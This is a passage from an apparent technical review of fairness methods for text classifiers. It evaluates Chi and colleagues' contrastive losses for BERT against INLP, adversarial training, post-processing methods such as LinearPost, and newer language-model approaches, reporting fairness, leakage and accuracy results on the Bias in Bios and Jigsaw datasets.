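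These are reasonable baselines, and adapting them was important because a method aimed at demographic parity would have been at a disadvantage. But the comparison left out the earlier contrastive method for text by Shen and colleagues, and Park and colleagues' loss for images, which could also be applied to BERT. The experiments therefore can't show whether this pair of losses is better than other fair contrastive losses.

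### What raising λ did

Chi and colleagues first asked whether λ could control the trade-off between performance and fairness. They tried values from 0 to 5 on Jigsaw and from 0 to 10 on the biographies. As λ increased, the gap generally shrank and F1 fell. This is the best evidence in the paper that L_CS-InfoNCE reduces unfairness, because only the weight on that loss changes.

Over the same range of λ, the gap changed more in two-stage training than in one-stage training, and two-stage F1 was similar or better. One possible reason is that in one-stage training the cross-entropy loss also shapes the encoder. This loss rewards any feature that helps predict the label, including features correlated with the group.

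Chi and colleagues also mapped the biography vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar vectors close together. With cross-entropy or supervised contrastive training, people of the same gender tended to form small clusters within an occupation. Adding L_CS-InfoNCE mixed the genders more, as expected from the analysis of the losses. But such maps can distort distances, so they are weak evidence about gender leakage. Chi and colleagues did not train a separate classifier to recover gender from the vectors, so the experiments don't directly measure the information that the method is supposed to remove.

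### The comparison with INLP and adversarial training

Two-stage training and INLP had the best trade-offs overall. Chi and colleagues plotted the main results without a table of exact values, so readers can only estimate most differences by eye. The text gives some approximate F1 scores for Jigsaw.

On the biographies, two-stage training and INLP had similar trade-offs, but two-stage training varied less between seeds. On Jigsaw, the better choice depended on how much performance a user would give up. Two-stage training reached the highest F1 of any method. INLP did better at F1 scores between about 0.62 and 0.64, while near 0.58 two-stage training had the smaller gap and more consistent results.

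An F1 of 0.58 is not very impressive on this test set if flagging every comment already gives 0.45, so many sites might not want to use the settings where the new method beat INLP on fairness. The new method also reached the highest F1, which is an advantage, but its fairness gap was larger there than at settings that favor fairness.

Both adversarial methods did consistently worse than the contrastive methods and INLP, especially on the biographies, and their results were less stable. This fits earlier evidence that adversaries are hard to train. The result might also partly reflect differences in tuning, since Chi and colleagues described a search over 64 combinations for their own two-stage method but only a few adversary weights for the adversarial methods.

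In the introduction, Chi and colleagues claimed that their methods "achieve the best trade-offs" compared with existing approaches to bias in text classification. This overstates the results. Only the two-stage version tied for best, and it performed about as well as INLP on one dataset and worse than INLP over part of the range on the other. In the abstract, they claimed only that the experiments show the methods are effective at balancing performance and fairness, which the results support.

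### INLP depends on where it starts

The strongest practical argument against INLP is in the paper's appendix. Chi and colleagues applied it to four encoders:

| Starting encoder | Result with INLP |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy training, saved at the best validation loss | The strong results in the main comparison |
| Cross-entropy training, saved after the last epoch | Almost no reduction in bias |
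| Supervised contrastive training | Poor results |
| Original BERT with no further training | Performance fell drastically as the number of rounds grew |

The first two encoders were trained with the same loss and differed only in when Chi and colleagues saved them. Someone who kept the final version, as is common, could run INLP and get almost no benefit. Chi and colleagues used the best starting point for INLP in their main comparison, which was fair to the method, but it means the plots for that comparison show what INLP can do under favorable conditions.

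In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues got more encouraging results with the original BERT. After 300 rounds, accuracy on the biographies fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, while their measure of the difference between men's and women's true positive rates fell from 0.184 to 0.095. They used a simpler final classifier and different measures, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Chi and colleagues ran up to 400 rounds on this dataset. Each round removes one direction from BERT's 768-dimensional space, so 400 rounds can remove more than half of it, and some loss of performance is unsurprising.

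INLP has an advantage that these tests don't measure. A user can try it at several strengths without retraining BERT, whereas each new value of λ requires training the encoder again.

### Sensitivity to other settings

The third research question was how sensitive the method is to its settings. For two-stage training, Chi and colleagues varied the temperature, batch size and type of text alteration. For each setting, they compared λ = 0 with λ = 5 on the biographies and with λ = 2 on Jigsaw. Adding the second loss consistently reduced the gap, while F1 stayed relatively high.

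Batch size is the most interesting of these because a small batch leaves many biographies without another text from the same occupation and gender. The gap still fell, perhaps because common occupations such as professor provide many comparisons. Chi and colleagues did not break down the gap by occupation, so rare occupations could have improved less or not at all.

These tests support the claim that the two-stage method is stable, at least on these datasets and with this encoder. They provide little evidence about the one-stage version, which Chi and colleagues left out here because it had performed worse.

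### Limitations and released code

Chi and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only attributes with two values and that treating gender as binary excludes some people. They did not test intersecting groups, such as Black women, although they argued that the theory also covers them. Measuring fairness for such groups on Jigsaw would be difficult because, as Koh and colleagues noted, some identities, and toxic comments in general, are too rare in the data for reliable estimates on their intersections. Koh and colleagues also pointed out that equal error rates need not mean equal treatment, because comments about some groups may be harder to judge.

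Needing group labels during training, though not afterward, is a significant drawback. More than a million Jigsaw comments have toxicity labels but no identity labels, and the second loss can't use them unless someone adds or predicts the missing labels.

The code that Chi and colleagues released on GitHub also includes the cross-entropy, INLP and adversarial baselines, and the repository links to processed copies of both datasets. Other researchers can use it to rerun the comparison and get the exact numbers, which the published plots don't show.

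## Do fair representations give fair decisions? Evidence and rival methods after the paper

Chi and colleagues tried to remove group information from BERT's vectors, but they judged the result only by the classifier's predictions. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) criticized this practice in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, naming Chi and colleagues among several teams that had claimed to produce fair representations but had tested only predictions. The criticism is accurate for Chi's paper but less fair to Ravfogel and colleagues, who were also named, because they had trained networks to recover gender from their cleaned word vectors.

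### Leakage and fairness in the same models

Shen and colleagues measured both properties in the same models. They also tested two contrastive methods of their own, which train a small encoder on

L_CE + α · L_task + β · L_group.

L_task is the usual supervised contrastive loss. L_group is the same loss calculated with group labels instead of task labels and multiplied by −1. The minus sign makes it push women's biographies apart and pull them toward men's, so the genders mix. One version compares all the texts in a batch and aims for demographic parity. The other compares only texts with the same task label and aims for equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates.

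The equal-opportunity version is closer to Chi and colleagues' method, since both push apart texts that share a label and a group. But L_group also directly pulls together texts with the same label from different groups. In Chi and colleagues' method, L_sup does this rather than L_CS-InfoNCE.

Shen and colleagues used Bias in Bios and a set of tweets labeled happy or sad, with the author's ethnicity inferred from dialect. In the training tweets, 80% of the happy ones were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English. In the test tweets, the four combinations of label and dialect were equally common. To compute the fairness score, they took the difference in true positive rate between groups for each task label, in percentage points, and subtracted the root mean square of these differences from 100. Leakage is how accurately a separate network, the attacker,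 identifies the group from the vectors.

| Method | Fairness, tweets | Leakage, tweets | Fairness, biographies | Leakage, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.2 | 87.9 | 85.1 | 98.0 |
| INLP | 85.6 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 97.6 |
| Adversarial training | 90.4 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| FairBatch (resamples the training data) | 90.6 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 98.0 |
| Gate (uses the group as an input) | 90.1 | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
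| Contrastive, all texts | 88.1 | 54.2 | 84.3 | 76.3 |
| Contrastive, within each label | 84.1 | 80.1 | 85.2 | 84.9 |

On the biographies, the contrastive methods removed the most gender information but did not improve fairness. Gate, which gives the classifier the person's gender, was among the fairest methods. On the tweets, both contrastive methods greatly improved fairness, but FairBatch improved it more without reducing leakage.

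Shen and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the two kinds of fairness, which was 0.072 on the tweets and −0.222 on the biographies. These figures are weaker evidence than the table, partly because each method was run only five times. To give five families of methods equal weight, Shen and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each family's results and drew 20,000 artificial points from it. The correlations therefore depend on five clusters, one of which is Gate, a method that leaks everything by design.

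They blamed the number of occupations for the poor results on the biographies, and tested this on subsets with two, four, six and eight occupations. The contrastive methods had one of the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness with two occupations and the worst with eight. But the equal-opportunity version didn't clearly improve fairness even with two, so the number of occupations can't be the whole explanation. Chi and colleagues' results also count against this explanation, since raising λ generally reduced their gap with all 28 occupations.

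Besides using a different loss, Shen and colleagues kept BERT frozen and trained only a small network on top of it, whereas Chi and colleagues trained BERT itself. Shen and colleagues also gave their two contrastive terms the same weight, so they didn't vary the strength of the fairness term separately, whereas Chi and colleagues did so with λ. Shen and colleagues' results give reason for caution about contrastive methods in general, but they don't show that Chi and colleagues' method fails.

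The contrastive loss of Park and colleagues did better in a later test on images. Tang, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *FairNVT*, re-implemented it on a vision transformer, an image model with an architecture similar to BERT's. They tested it on four tasks, each with two labels and two groups, and measured the average difference in true and false positive rates:

| Task and sensitive attribute | No correction | Park and colleagues' loss |
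|---|---|---|
| Smiling, gender | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| Big nose, age | 22.0 | 11.5 |
| Wavy hair, gender | 27.6 | 16.1 |
| Gender, age | 3.1 | 1.1 |

On two of the tasks, this was the smallest gap of any method, including Tang and colleagues' own. Accuracy also rose on all four tasks, by up to 3.5 points, so some of the improvement may come from differences in training rather than from the fairness part of the loss. Still, contrastive learning can reduce equalized odds gaps when there are only two labels.

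### Why hiding the group may not help

Chi and colleagues' theory partly answers Shen and colleagues. Leakage includes any information about the group that comes from the true label, and equalized odds permits this. Suppose two occupations are equally common, and women make up 90% of one and 10% of the other. A vector that contains only the true occupation satisfies equalized odds perfectly, but an attacker can use it to guess gender with 90% accuracy. Only leakage within each occupation matters for equalized odds, and neither team measured it.

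This reply works for the biographies but not for the tweets. Happy and sad tweets in the test set were equally likely to be in either dialect, so knowing the sentiment gives no clue to the dialect. Any leakage there must come from differences within each sentiment.

Another, simpler reason why less leakage may not mean more fairness is that a little leakage can be enough for a large gap between groups. Suppose a classifier recognizes 80% of male surgeons and 65% of female surgeons. An attacker who sees only its predictions could guess "man" whenever the classifier predicts "surgeon" and "woman" otherwise. These guesses would be right for 80% of the men and 35% of the women, an average of 57.5%. A gap of 15 points therefore requires only 7.5 points of leakage above chance.

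If c is the best possible attacker's average accuracy on the two groups within an occupation, the gap in true positive rates can't exceed 2c − 1. When c is 85%, the gap can be anything from 0 to 70 points. The uncorrected classifier's typical gap on the biographies was about 15 points, so reducing leakage from 98% to 85% didn't guarantee a smaller gap. This comparison is rough because the published leakage covers all occupations together, but it shows why error rates can stay the same after a large drop in leakage, and why only leakage close to chance guarantees a small gap.

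Tang and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they could reduce leakage and unfairness separately. Their method keeps a pretrained encoder frozen and adds two small trainable modules, one for the task and one for the sensitive attribute. It adds random noise to the second module's output before the classifier uses it. A separate penalty discourages the classifier from giving the positive label to one group more often than the other. They switched these parts on and off for the task of recognizing smiles, with gender as the sensitive attribute:

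| Training | Attacker's accuracy | Gap in share labeled smiling | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither noise nor penalty | 98.9 | 14.1 | 3.8 |
| Noise only | 54.2 | 14.8 | 4.8 |
| Penalty only | 98.9 | 8.6 | 4.4 |
| Noise and penalty | 53.0 | 9.8 | 3.1 |

Noise made gender much harder to recover from the vectors but didn't narrow either gap. The penalty narrowed the gap it targets but left gender as easy to recover as before. The equalized odds gap fell only when noise and the penalty were used together. Each row is a single run, so the differences of about a point in the last column could be chance, but the main pattern is too large to be chance.

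Attackers can also miss information. In the full version of the method, the classifier labeled women and men as smiling at rates 9.1 points apart. By the reasoning above, an attacker who saw only those labels could average 54.6% accuracy across the two groups. The trained attacker averaged only 51.7%, even though it had the entire vector. When Tang and colleagues averaged 50 noisy copies of the sensitive part of each vector, the attacker's accuracy rose to 92.5%. Shen and colleagues rightly call their own leakage figures lower bounds.

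### Correcting decisions instead of vectors

If the goal is fair decisions, it may be easier to correct them directly. Zhao moved in this direction after the 2022 paper. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, introduced LinearPost, which leaves the trained model alone and changes how its outputs become labels. For a text x, it chooses the label y that minimizes

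r(x, y) + Σₖ g(x, k) · w(y, k).

Here r(x, y) is the estimated probability that y is the wrong label. For equalized odds, each k is a combination of group and true label, such as harmless comments that mention a particular identity. The term g(x, k) is the estimated probability that x belongs to k, and the weight w(y, k) makes it harder or easier to give label y to members of k.

Suppose a model gives a comment a 0.55 probability of being toxic. The risk of error is 0.45 if the filter flags the comment and 0.55 if it doesn't, so an ordinary filter flags it. If the filter too often flags harmless comments that mention a particular identity, LinearPost might give flagging a weight of 0.3 for harmless comments that mention the identity and −0.2 for other harmless comments. If the model's probabilities for these two cases are 0.40 and 0.05, the adjusted score for flagging is 0.45 + 0.12 − 0.01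 = 0.56. This is higher than the 0.55 for not flagging, so the comment stays up.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model to estimate the label and the group together from the text, with no fairness constraint.
2. If strict fairness is important, calibrate the estimates so that, for example, 40% of the texts with an estimate of 0.40 really belong to the combination.
3. Solve a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, to find the weights that meet a chosen fairness limit with the lowest expected error. This step needs texts but no labels.

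Unlike Hardt and colleagues' post-processing, LinearPost doesn't need the group label for every new case, because it estimates the group from the text. To do this, it trains a model to detect the information that Chi and colleagues wanted to remove. That could be a problem for an organization that isn't allowed to infer people's gender or race.

Xian and Zhao proved that the rule is optimal if the estimates of r and g are exact (apart from ties, which they break with a little random noise). If g is inexact but sufficiently well calibrated, the rule still meets the fairness limit but may make more errors than necessary. They tested the rule on four tabular tasks and Bias in Bios, where equalized odds for 28 occupations and two genders produced 3,136 constraints. They used fine-tuned BERT models for the biographies and averaged five runs.

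Training-time methods could be more accurate than LinearPost, but in most cases they couldn't reach the same high levels of fairness, especially on tasks with more than two labels. Xian and Zhao thought this was likely because training-time methods are hard to optimize. Software can solve a linear program exactly, whereas an encoder and an adversary are trained against each other, and the training may never converge. This explanation is plausible, but the only training-time method Xian and Zhao tested on the biographies was adversarial. Chi and colleagues had already found adversarial training worse and less stable than their own method, so a comparison with contrastive training could turn out differently.

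LinearPost has drawbacks too. Accuracy can fall quickly when the fairness limit is very strict. Because of the random noise, two people with identical texts may occasionally get different decisions. A site that later makes its filter stricter also has to recalculate the weights. Xian and Zhao note that fair representations can avoid this last problem, because their fairness doesn't depend on the cutoff.

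Other post-processing methods have been much less successful. Kuzmin, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models*, found that training-time methods and rebalanced training data usually did better than post-processing. The post-processing methods they tested erase group information from finished vectors, as INLP does. On a two-occupation version of the biographies, one such method, LEACE, reduced accuracy from 96.7% to 60.5% when they applied it to the classifier's last hidden layer for every text. This loss came largely from changing predictions that didn't need correction. A selective version, which erased the information throughout the classifier but used the new predictions only where they differed most from the old ones, had an accuracy of 93.2% and a fairness score of 96.7, compared with a fairness score of 90.4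 for the uncorrected model.

Zhao has continued to work on post-processing. Adams (2025), in *CS professor Han Zhao wins two NSF awards*, reports a grant of $600,000 from the US National Science Foundation, running to July 2030, for "Efficient and Trustworthy Machine Learning via Post-Processing." The project includes group fairness and methods that scale to large language models.

### Newer language models

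BERT dates from 2018, and a stronger encoder might make fewer unfair errors without any correction. Leteno and colleagues tested this in 2025 by replacing BERT with SFR-Embedding-2_R, which turns texts into vectors using the much larger Mistral-7B language model. On the biographies, the uncorrected classifier's accuracy at recognizing occupations rose from 82.3% to 85.5%, but the gap between men and women narrowed only slightly, with the fairness score rising from 85.1 to 86.1.

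Corrections still helped with the new vectors:

| Method, with the Mistral-based vectors | Accuracy | Fairness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 85.5 | 86.1 | 97.9 |
| Leteno and colleagues' method | 85.2 | 90.0 | 97.8 |
| Adversarial training | 84.8 | 90.3 | 89.1 |
| Gate with rebalanced training data | 84.4 | 92.7 | 99.9 |

The method with the best fairness score again used the group explicitly, and it lost 1.1 points of accuracy. Leteno and colleagues train one network to predict the group and another to predict the task label, and penalize statistical dependence between the two networks' hidden layers. This improved fairness while leaving overall leakage almost unchanged.

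Their method also needs far fewer group labels than Chi and colleagues' losses. With BERT vectors, the fairness score was 89.0 when they trained the gender network on 1% of the biographies, and 88.9 when they trained it on 8,640 artificial sentences from another dataset. Gender is an easy case because pronouns and similar words reveal it. When they removed gendered words from a different outside dataset, they needed an extra step to adapt the gender network to the biographies.

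Tang and colleagues also tried their noise method on biographies, using a frozen BERT. It raised accuracy from 72.8% to 80.6% and reduced the demographic parity gap from 2.0 to 1.6 points. INLP had a similar gap, 1.7 points, but its accuracy was only 76.4%. Tang and colleagues reported no equalized odds results for this task, so we can't tell whether error rates became more similar for men and women in the same occupation. None of the teams that compared methods on biographies (Tang's, Shen's, Xian and Zhao's, Kuzmin's and Leteno's) included Chi and colleagues' pair of losses.

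Many developers now skip classifier training and ask a language model for the label. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, gave 30,000 biographies to 16 open models and asked each model to choose from the 28 occupations, without giving it any examples. Accuracy ranged from 13.9% to 74.6%, so even the best model, Gemma2-9B, was less accurate than a classifier trained on frozen BERT vectors. None of the 16 had more than 9 billion parameters, however, and larger models would probably do better.

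Kher and colleagues measured how much the predicted occupations of men and women differed overall, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 100 means no overlap. Gemma2-9B scored 23.5, and most of the other models scored between 20 and 29. A model with an accuracy of only 28.7% had the lowest score, 13.3. Like any measure of demographic parity, this one doesn't distinguish real differences between men's and women's occupations from unequal errors.

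Kher and colleagues' data on toxicity filters show again that a poor classifier can have a low gap. They used existing answers from 56 language models, mostly from 2022 and 2023, to 2,000 comments, half mentioning Black people and half mentioning white people. The gap in how often a model called the two kinds of comment toxic ranged from 0 to 76.1 points. Four models had a gap of 0.0 and an accuracy of 70.6%. Answering "not toxic" every time would give the same accuracy, since 29.4% of the comments were toxic. Only six of the 56 models were more accurate.

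Developers can also prompt a model to be fair. Leteno and colleagues cite 2024 work by Atwood and colleagues that found limits to this approach and better trade-offs from adding a fairness penalty during training. Prompting needs no group labels or training, but a developer would still need labeled examples from each group to check whether it made the error rates more equal.
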